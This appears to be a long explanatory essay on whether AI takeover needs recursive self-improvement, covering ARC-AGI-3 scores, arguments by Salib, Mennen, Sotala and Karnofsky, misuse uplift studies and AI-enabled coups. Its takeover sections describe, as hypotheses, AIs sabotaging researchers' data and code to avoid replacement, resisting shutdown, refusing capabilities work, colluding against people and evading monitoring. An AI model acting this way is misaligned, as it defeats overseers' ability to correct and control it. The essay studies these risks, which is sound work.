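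The brain uses little energy compared with present-day AI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize assumes that a brain runs on 20 watts and calculates that the electricity it would need to play one of the test games would cost less than a tenth of a cent. OpenAI's model cost about $340 a game on its highest-scoring run, or about 500,000 times as much. The comparison isn't exact, because the model's price also covers chips and staff.

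But Cannell's argument limits only the computing done per watt, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Even if its chips were only as efficient as brains, it could do as much computing as 50 million people, and engineers could connect the chips in ways that brains in separate skulls can't be connected. His argument also covers only the energy each calculation takes, so it doesn't show that the brain performs the best possible calculations for learning.

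### Where the ball may be flat

The history of evolution suggests that human intelligence is far from any upper limit. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. By evolution's standards, then, civilisation appeared very soon after brains were capable of it, which left little time for better brains to evolve first. People may therefore be close to the minimum intelligence that a civilisation needs, just as the first animals to fly were probably poor fliers.

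This is a good argument about science and engineering, which are recent, but it is weaker against Chollet's claim about learning. Animals risk injury or death while they gain experience, so natural selection has favoured quick learning for hundreds of millions of years. Human brains could therefore be near the maximum for learning from a few examples, even if they are near the minimum for building a civilisation.

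Towell challenges Chollet's view that external tools make up for a small working memory. People can consider only about seven items at once. A notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time and may never notice a pattern that involves all of them.

An extreme example makes this clearer. Suppose a disease appears whenever an odd number of 20 genes are active, and each gene is independently active half the time. Someone who knows the state of any 19 genes has learned nothing about who will fall ill, because the pattern exists only in all 20 together. Once somebody explains the rule, a person with a pencil can apply it one gene at a time. The notes help with using the rule, but not much with discovering it. (Neural networks struggle to discover patterns of this extreme kind too, so a large working memory isn't enough by itself.)

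Towell gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The problem is hard because thousands of parts of a protein affect one another at once, and biologists with supercomputers had worked on it for decades. AlphaFold shows that a machine can handle a problem that people with ordinary tools could not. It doesn't show that a machine learns more efficiently, since its developers trained it on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. Chollet could also call AlphaFold one of humanity's external tools, but this tool does the part of the thinking that people can't.

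Towell's other main objection uses the no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet cited in 2017. A learner that is close to optimal for one range of problems may not be close to optimal for another. Towell thinks human intelligence is close to optimal only for the kinds of problems that evolution tested.

Chollet's 2019 definition fits this better than his ball analogy does. It ties intelligence to a chosen range of tasks, and he described human thinking as highly specialised. He gave the example that people are almost perfect at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, because the task resembles finding their way around. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest remaining point. They also handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

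In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) likewise question whether humans are truly general, and argue that AI should specialise. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make. If they are right, headroom differs between abilities. There could be almost none in learning a simple game and a great deal in seeing how 500 variables interact.

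### How far AI algorithms could still improve

Even if human intelligence were the limit, AI could still have a lot of room to improve. Comparing the computation used in training gives a rough measure of the gap. By the estimate used earlier, a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. GPT-4's training took almost 70 times as many, yet GPT-4 was much less capable than an adult at many tasks. A method as efficient as the brain should therefore need less than a seventieth of the computation used to train GPT-4 to produce a system at least as good.

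Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a 70-fold improvement takes between four and five years. If AI made this research ten times as fast, the same improvement would take less than six months. The gap could well be larger than 70-fold, because nobody knows how much computing power GPT-4's methods would need to match an adult in every respect.

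Davidson and Houlden also tried to include improvements beyond the brain. They guessed that after AI takes over AI research, software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. Even at the low end, developers could train models as if they had a million times as many chips. Such a wide range mainly shows how little anyone knows about the limit.

Such gains don't contradict Chollet. Developers could use a millionfold improvement to run many more copies, or to train far larger systems, even if none of them could learn a coin's bias from fewer tosses. But his limit would then do little to restrain a takeoff, because most of the increase in power would come from the number of copies and the size of the systems, which it doesn't cover.

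### What the 2026 mathematics results measure

Mathematics provides the most dramatic recent evidence of AI exceeding human performance. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge released the proof found with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, during a wave of results from AI. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and the annual rate was about 16 times the previous single-year record of four.

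Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Most of AI's results were therefore not lucky counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases.

These results measure total capability. They don't show that any model learns mathematics from fewer examples than a person does, because AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of mathematics, including automatically checked practice problems. In Chollet's formula, the skill in the numerator has risen greatly, but the priors and experience in the denominator may have risen greatly too.

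The results do count against Chollet's view that people can get most of a machine's advantages from tools. Mathematicians had computers, libraries and paper between 1992 and 2025, but they resolved fewer of these problems in those 33 years than the 2026 wave did in six months. If AI managed this without learning more efficiently than people, then speed, memory and copying matter far more than Chollet's post suggests. The results also show that human performance can fall far short of the best possible, even in a field that has attracted brilliant people for centuries.

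### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes much closer to testing Chollet's claim. It consists of simple games on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public could finish it on their first attempt.

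The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and not just on whether the player wins. For each completed level it is

(actions by a typical successful person / actions by the AI)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
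|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures come from ARC Prize, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that it changed the human baseline after launch. The original baseline was the second-best tester, which allowed one person's lucky guess to set the standard for a level. The change made high scores easier to get, but it can't explain most of the rise, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% months later.

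In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the fair comparison was with 62.7%.

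However, the adapted setup was not built specially for the test. In July's dispute over an earlier model, Chollet ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. People also keep their train of thought from one move to the next.

The gap between the setups is relevant to the argument about notebooks. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with notes alone at its highest reasoning effort, but 96.7% even at its lowest effort setting when its earlier reasoning was preserved. For this model, at least, written notes were a poor substitute for memory. The result is about a machine, not a person, but it supports Towell's view that storing information outside a mind is not the same as having it available while thinking.

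A score of 100% doesn't show how far a model surpasses people, because the cap gives an AI slightly more efficient than the baseline the same score as one ten times as efficient. Action counts are more informative. In the adapted setup, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from AI.

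The gap between an AI and a person could be larger in learning than in total actions. Suppose a level takes 8 actions for someone who already knows the rules. If a typical person takes 20, they spend about 12 of them exploring. An AI that takes 10 uses half as many actions, but it spends only about 2 exploring, a sixth as many as the person.

This is evidence of efficient learning, since each action is a small amount of experience with an unfamiliar game. It doesn't refute Chollet, partly because the comparison is with ordinary members of the public, and he was talking about smart people. People vary a great deal on these games. Some testers beat the human baseline by a wide margin, while OpenAI estimates in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the average tester would score 48% on the easier public games.

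Second, the test counts experience within the game but not what the model learned beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* says developers could train a model on millions of similar puzzles to reduce its need to adapt. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier tests, deliberately or not. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of bare numbers, the model matched the numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are meant to be unlike the public ones, which makes this shortcut harder but not impossible.

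Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports that a much smaller system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics chip. The system tested guesses about each game's rules and saved the confirmed ones in files, without any training of its weights on the test games. Frieder built it for this contest, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than GPT-6.2 Astra's. But the best general models had scored under 1% nine months earlier, so there was clearly a lot of room for better software. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component, which fits steady improvement better than a one-off jump.

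### Easy questions and small amounts of data

AI still makes mistakes that people rarely make. Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, though at least one model had gotten each of them wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

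This exam also measures capability rather than learning, because the models answer from what they already know. It doesn't show how far intelligence could rise above the human level. It supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description of AI as strange, since models from the period when AI solved famous mathematical problems could still misread a simple picture. An AI that is far better than people at research and worse at seeing might need human help in a laboratory, but it would need much less help to write code.

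A direct test of Chollet's claim would have to limit what a machine knows at the start. Vakde comes close in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. He spent an hour and a half training a small network from scratch on about a thousand of Chollet's original puzzles, with no text from the internet. The network solved 44% of the test puzzles and 7% of those in the harder second set. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2, which had vastly more training, scored 98.5% and 95.8% on the foundation's versions of the two tests.

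People come to these puzzles with instincts about objects and space and years of experience of the world, so Vakde's network was at a disadvantage. But the large models' high scores depend heavily on what they learned beforehand, and machines that have to learn from little data still do much worse than people. Learning algorithms could therefore improve a great deal before they reach the human level, and nobody has yet measured how much room there is above it.

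## Takeover by an AI that has not improved itself

An AI might be capable of improving itself a great deal and still not do it. The classic argument assumes that any capable AI would try to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. If he is right, the self-improvement loop is less likely than many people assume. But an AI might still take control from people, using only the abilities its developers gave it.

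### Why an AI might not build a stronger one

Alignment is the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The usual argument that a highly capable AI would threaten people has three premises:

1. A very capable system can have almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and to acquire power and resources.
3. Alignment is hard.

Salib points out that all three apply equally when the maker is a machine. An AI that builds a stronger AI takes the same risk as the people who built the first one, since its successor might compete with it for resources or destroy it. (Salib writes that AIs would "fear" improvement, but he means only that they would act as if they did.)

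Salib doubts that an AI could simply give its successor its own goal, because training can instil a different goal from the one intended. Suppose people train an AI by rewarding it for every paper clip it makes. During training it makes them by bending metal, so it may end up pursuing bent metal instead of paper clips. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, they rewarded an AI for opening chests in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

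Suppose the paper-clip AI trains a stronger AI with the same reward. The new system discovers that casting clips is faster than bending them, and comes to pursue casting. It earns more reward than the first AI, but its goal is different, so the two would compete for the world's metal. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own goal among billions of weights and put the same goal into its successor, and nobody knows how to do that.

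Retraining itself would not avoid the problem, because the retrained AI might have different goals too. Even exact copies could become rivals if, for example, each wanted to maximise the amount of metal that it bent itself. Salib accepts that running on faster chips is less risky, but an AI might have to build a chip factory first, which would give people a better chance of noticing.

On this account, an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger and align a successor.

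| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's first rating of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves until it recognises the danger, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without stopping | High |
| Recognise, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can improve itself and align the result | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

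Salib thinks AI will most likely recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align a successor last, because this order runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. Most people can understand why a stronger AI might be dangerous, few can do leading AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability for a time, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did. An AI that learned alignment first would be dangerous, but Salib argues this is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. In that case people would probably solve alignment soon too, since they can already improve AI.

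*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* uses similar reasoning to reach a stronger conclusion, that a misaligned fast takeoff is impossible if people can build only misaligned AIs that cannot solve alignment themselves. This overlooks the one-off jump, in which people build a far more capable system without needing any AI to agree.

### When improvement happens anyway

Aligning a new AI may be easier for an AI than for people. People want an AI to share human values, which they can't fully write down. An AI needs only a successor that resembles itself, and the method used to train it has already produced one such system. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* makes this argument. The commenter expects an AI as good as a top human researcher to find many acceptable ways to improve, such as choosing better material to learn from. If this is right,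 Salib's reassurance fails, because an AI could find alignment easy even while people still find it hard.

An AI could also proceed in small steps and check each new version before building the next, but small risks add up. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that they survive 50 steps is about 61%. An AI with no better way to reach its goals might accept that risk.

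It would also have a lot of labour available for the problem. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes 10,000 copies of the best human researchers working at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 years of research in a year. The essay gives this as a reason for hope, since developers could use that labour for alignment. But misaligned AIs could use the same labour to align successors to themselves.

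Other AIs might not care whether their goals change. Some people strongly object to their values changing in the future, and others don't mind. A comment on *AGI systems and humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* suggests that AI systems might vary in the same way, and that some might become much more capable than people before they settle on coherent goals.

Current models already help build their successors. Claude, for example, writes most of Anthropic's code. Salib notes that even GPT-4 could explain why a stronger AI might threaten a weaker one, so models can evidently describe the danger without acting on it. His argument concerns AIs that plan around lasting goals of their own, so current models don't refute it, but they do show that AI can contribute a great deal to AI research before it has such goals.

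Finally, people may improve an AI that would rather not be improved. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* urges AI systems to turn down such work, but accepts that a company could keep retraining a model until it complied. A commenter adds that AIs face the same race as companies, because if one refuses, a competitor's AI may go ahead. Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than people, because they might show each other their code or predict the behaviour of exact copies, and because there would be few of them at first. Another commenter describes a tabletop exercise in which the AIs, all misaligned, refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't expect to control the result. But such an exercise mostly shows how its participants think an AI would reason.

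Refusing to improve itself therefore doesn't make an AI safe from replacement. Salib suggests that AIs might respond by secretly corrupting researchers' data and adding errors to their code. To remove the threat for good, an AI would have to stop such research everywhere and prevent people from shutting it down. One commenter calls this "roughly equivalent to taking over the world". Salib presents the sabotage as a way AIs might save people from superintelligence, but his argument also implies that an AI that can't safely build a successor, and expects people to build one soon, has a motive to take over before then.

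### Whether AI learns to design AI or gain power first

To take over, such an AI would need a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power over everyone else to pursue its goals without effective interference. In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, Alex Mennen (2017) compares when an AI would gain this advantage with when an intelligence explosion would begin. An explosion begins once an AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at creating better AI, while a decisive advantage requires it to be sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world. Which comes first depends on whether AI is relatively better at designing AI or at gaining power.

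Suppose an AI's design ability and its ability to take over both double every year. It now has half the design ability it needs to start an intelligence explosion and an eighth of the ability it needs to take over. It can start the explosion after one year. At the old pace, it would need two more years before it could take over, but the explosion shortens that wait. If the two fractions were swapped, the AI could take over after one year, two years before it could start an explosion.

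Mennen argued only that power could plausibly come first. In 2017 AI was poor at programming AI, so it would not have been surprising if the task had proved unusually hard for machines. Companies have since trained AI intensively for programming and research, and it has become very good at both, which suggests that the task is not unusually hard. To take over, an AI would also have to overcome everyone who might resist, including armies and security services, whereas to start an explosion it has to outperform the people who do AI research.

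Other considerations make a takeover without an explosion more plausible. An AI might find a single weakness that people had never thought of, whereas a self-improvement loop needs a long series of discoveries and the computing power to test them. An AI might also hold back from improving itself. Mennen made this point before Salib, and added that an AI has less reason to hold back if it can pass on an explicit description of its preferences, which modern systems lack.

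Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI describe a similar case in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). The first general AI's mind might be so complicated that the AI could invent a technology capable of killing everyone before it understood itself well enough to improve itself. They say the big lesson of the previous decade was that people might stumble into building AI that can do "crazy stuff before it does much self-improvement".

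They still think there is a decent chance that self-improvement will matter early on. They say MIRI emphasised the loop mainly to show that AI could far exceed humans, which many people doubted at the time, and not because it was confident that the first general AI would be a seed AI. A critical review attached to the essay objects that MIRI planned to build a seed AI when it was called the Singularity Institute. Whichever account is right, the loop was never the only support for the claim that AI could far exceed humans. AlphaGo Zero, for example, far exceeded them at Go without redesigning itself.

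### When a small advantage is enough

Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) argues that a fast takeoff would be enough to give an AI a decisive advantage but isn't necessary. An AI that becomes vastly superior at everything can overcome human defences. But an AI might also succeed with a modest lead in one important field, such as biological warfare, if attack is easier than defence there.

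Sotala's point that defenders have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attacks, they have only a 37% chance of stopping them all. But Schneier also observes that society mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it.

An AI may not get a hundred attempts, either. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of giving it control and a 10% chance of leading people to discover the plan and stop the AI for good. Its overall chance of success is then about 9%. If the risk of discovery falls to 1%, the chance of success rises to 50%. An AI with a small advantage could therefore be very dangerous unless people watched it closely.

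An AI that took over would also need to keep itself running. If it depended on power stations that people operated, it would soon stop running after destroying civilisation. In Sotala's scenario, the AI therefore has moderate skill at production and logistics as well as an offensive advantage. One of his readers points out that an AI could sustain itself more easily as people automate factories and infrastructure.

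An AI's goals affect how much ability it needs to take over. An AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi could use methods that killed many people, while one that cared about the happiness of people now alive would need a less destructive and probably more difficult plan. Sotala adds that an AI in immediate danger of destruction might attack even if it was unsure whether it could rebuild. An AI that expected its developers to replace it could be in that position.

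### Numbers, speed and coordination

An AI no smarter than people might still be able to take over if enough copies of it were running. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky considers an AI that can do roughly the same intellectual work as a person at a computer, and no better. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimates that if it arrived around 2036, its developers could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times Google's workforce, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more chips and more copies.

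The estimate assumes that training takes a lot of compute. If Byrnes is right that about ten chips could train a human-level AI, those chips could run far fewer copies than the estimate gives. The rest would have to run on other chips, though Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies.

Running an AI faster has a similar effect to running more copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a possible AI whose developers could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 20 times human speed, a million copies would do 20 million years of human work in a year. Thinking that would take people ten years would take six months, although experiments, factories and human decisions would still move at their usual pace. Amodei compares such a system to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks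 it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. His example suggests that speed and numbers matter, but it doesn't show what they could do on their own, because each of his AIs is also smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

Having more copies helps only if they can divide up the work. Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves, which shows how badly a crowd can combine its abilities. A few million well-organised copies could do more than a few hundred million that got in each other's way. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers within about a year, or that they would all be useful outside certain industries. But it says that Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't need so many, and it still finds a takeover plausible.

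The copies would also have to cooperate against people. Salib's argument suggests this could be difficult, because if each copy's goals refer to itself, the copies might be rivals. They could still have a common interest in avoiding shutdown, just as competing countries can form an alliance. But a copy that would gain more by reporting the others than by joining them could expose the plan.

Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to turn off the computers would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large group of AIs to find machines that people could not easily shut down, for example with the help of human allies. Securing such machines would be hardest at the start, when the AIs still depended on computers that their developers owned and could inspect.

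### What a takeover still requires

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three conditions for AI systems to escape human control. They must have the capabilities to undermine that control, a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Removing the self-improvement loop mainly affects the first condition, because it takes away one way to acquire the capabilities. It doesn't give an AI better goals or keep it away from important computer systems.

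Victoria Krakovna argued in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) that general AI would threaten humanity's survival even if an intelligence explosion were impossible, though she considered one relatively likely. She expected companies and governments to have strong incentives to keep making AI more powerful, whether or not AI could improve itself. Human values would still be hard to specify, and an AI that understood them perfectly might not adopt them.

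She illustrates the problem of goals with an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. This met the stated requirement in a way nobody intended, and it required no superhuman intelligence.

An unintended solution is very different from an attempt to seize power, however. Some people argue that training an AI to achieve many different goals will inevitably make it seek power, because power helps with most of them. Amodei considers this a vague argument that people have mistaken for proof. He says real models pick up many humanlike motivations from their training text, rather than relentlessly pursuing a single goal. He still regards misalignment as a real risk, because training can produce strange and destructive behaviour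 for many other reasons.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the available tests and finds emerging evidence of strategic deception and reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The evidence on situational awareness, an AI's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, remains highly contested. Overall, the review rates the plausibility of losing control as weak, but attributes this to immature testing rather than a finding that the risk is low.

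Opportunity is the condition people can change most directly. They decide which systems an AI may use, how closely they monitor it, and whether they can shut it down. These decisions matter regardless of how the AI became capable, but they give much less protection against an AI that can outwit the people who enforce them.

### How much warning people would get

Mennen expects a takeover attempt to be easier to survive if the AI has not gone through an intelligence explosion. Such an AI would probably surpass people by a smaller margin, so its attempt would be more likely to fail. Containment would also be more useful, whereas Mennen thinks it is probably hopeless after an explosion. People would have more chance to notice misaligned behaviour and correct it. A less capable AI would also be worse at exploiting differences between the goals people gave it and the goals they meant.

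Mennen also expects these dangers to be easier to foresee, because they involve no rapid increase in ability. He suggests that people planning far ahead might therefore concentrate on intelligence explosions and leave other dangers until later.

That advice fails for a one-off jump. Byrnes expects his new design to look unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence. People would have few chances to learn from the mistakes of slightly weaker versions, and the new system might be far more capable than humans from the start. An explosion could even give more warning than a jump, because developers might see their research accelerate over several generations of AI, as METR believes it has at Anthropic, while a jump might follow years of ordinary progress. Mennen's reassurance therefore applies to gradual progress, and progress without a loop can be sudden.

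Krakovna doubts that human institutions could keep up with an AI even if it took months or years to reach human or superhuman ability. A slow takeoff also wouldn't necessarily give people evidence that a takeover was coming. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people who have mostly avoided hopeless attacks start fighting once they think they can win.

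Some AIs might attack too early. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests that the first to try will tend to be those that most overestimate their chances, so early attempts are likely to fail and serve as warnings. The author replies that developers are trying to prevent such attempts, and that the better they are at it, the more capable the first AI to get past them will be, and the more likely it is to succeed.

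### One dominant AI or many

In an intelligence explosion, one AI might pull so far ahead that no other could oppose it. Mennen thinks that without an explosion, it is much more likely that several AIs would gain decisive advantages over people but not over each other. One of his readers describes a world in which companies have sold roughly human-level AIs everywhere for many purposes. No single AI would dominate, and people would have to deal with a complicated mix of human and AI interests.

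A slow takeoff doesn't rule out one group gaining an overwhelming lead. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue that this could happen in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but he later added a note saying that his original argument contained a big mistake, so it is weak support. A one-off jump is a more likely way for one AI to dominate without an explosion, especially if its developers keep the method secret.

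A comment on *The Problem* argues that if AIs about as good as people at a broad range of skills exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the stronger AIs will emerge into a very different world from today's. Defenders could use the earlier AIs to search for security flaws or monitor other AIs, so an attacker would have to overcome people and their AIs working together.

Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries is no protection if their AIs cooperate against humans. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of people, and some of the systems that defenders relied on might side with the other AIs. But the AIs would not necessarily cooperate. By Salib's reasoning, a stronger AI with different goals threatens a weaker one, so the weaker AI might be safer helping people restrain it.

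The number of independent AIs may also be much smaller than the number of copies. If three companies supply nearly all the AI in use, a hundred million copies could have only three basic sets of goals, and a flaw in one company's training could affect tens of millions of copies at once.

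## Which other dangers depend on self-improvement and which do not

AI could cause a catastrophe without turning against anyone. Terrorists could use it to make a weapon, and a few officials or executives could use it to seize a government. People could also lose their influence gradually, without anybody planning it. None of these dangers requires an AI that improves itself, but they differ in how capable the AI has to be.

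### Misuse

Misuse requires an AI that can supply skills its user lacks. The AI doesn't have to surpass the best human experts, because even a specialist's ordinary knowledge could be dangerous if anyone could use it. AI companies and governments worry particularly about biological weapons.

By early 2025, AI was very good at written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But laboratory work also takes practical skills that people find hard to put into words. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with the practical work.

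In a randomized trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading models from mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

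The difference is not statistically significant, but nine successes are too few to rule out a fairly large effect. The result is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions but often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

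Those models are now more than a year old. Anthropic judges its newer models against two thresholds. The lower one is for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one is for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached only the lower threshold, but called its decision about the higher one "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

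Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) comes to the same conclusion about both thresholds for Mythos 5.1. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, so the model seems to have made up for much of the missing expertise. In exercises about weapons, however, it rarely produced new ideas. It also made serious numerical errors, which users without the relevant expertise were less likely to catch.

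Even a good plan has to be carried out in a laboratory, where most of the beginners in the 2025 trial failed. Their failure offers little reassurance about potential attackers with scientific training. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

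In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody knows what result would have changed it. He also doubts that such tests would reveal a step change in advance.

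A one-off jump would matter because preventing misuse currently depends heavily on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. A developer can maintain such safeguards as long as the model runs on computers the developer controls. If training a human-level AI is as cheap as Byrnes expects, a great many groups could train one without safeguards. A one-off jump of that kind could therefore make misuse harder to prevent than an intelligence explosion inside a single company would.

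### Seizure of power by a small group

People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders. In 1920 the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp and his allies occupied Berlin with several thousand troops. Civil servants refused to cooperate, a general strike paralysed the country, and the coup collapsed within days. A strike would be much less effective against plotters who had AI to run the ministries and robots to keep the power stations working.

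Davidson and two colleagues described three routes to such a coup in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*:

- A political or military leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally.
- Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty before governments and armies adopt them.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into computer systems.

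Replacing officials and soldiers requires neither a self-improvement loop nor superhuman intelligence. The AI only has to do their jobs about as well as they do, although replacing soldiers also takes many machines. A secret loyalty doesn't require a loop either, but a loop could help it last, because a model that helps build its successor might pass the loyalty on.

Exclusive access to an AI is useful for a coup only if that AI is far ahead of everyone else's. An intelligence explosion or a one-off jump could provide such a lead. A group could also gain a military advantage from an AI that designs better drones, even if the AI never helps to build another AI. When Anthropic assesses the danger of automated research, it considers energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, because rapid progress in any of them could upset the global balance of power.

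Better alignment might not prevent a coup. If alignment means that an AI reliably obeys its operator, it removes a protection people have relied on, which is that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, but the plotters might include the people who control the training.

The need for physical force is a better reason for doubt. Armies and police forces still consist mostly of people, and an AI that can do only office work can't defeat them. Plotters would have to win over enough soldiers or acquire enough autonomous weapons, and other people might notice either attempt. This obstacle will shrink as armies automate, whether or not AI improves itself.

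### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a coup or a takeover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, fight, pay taxes and make decisions. If AI does these things instead, the institutions could keep running but serve people less and less.

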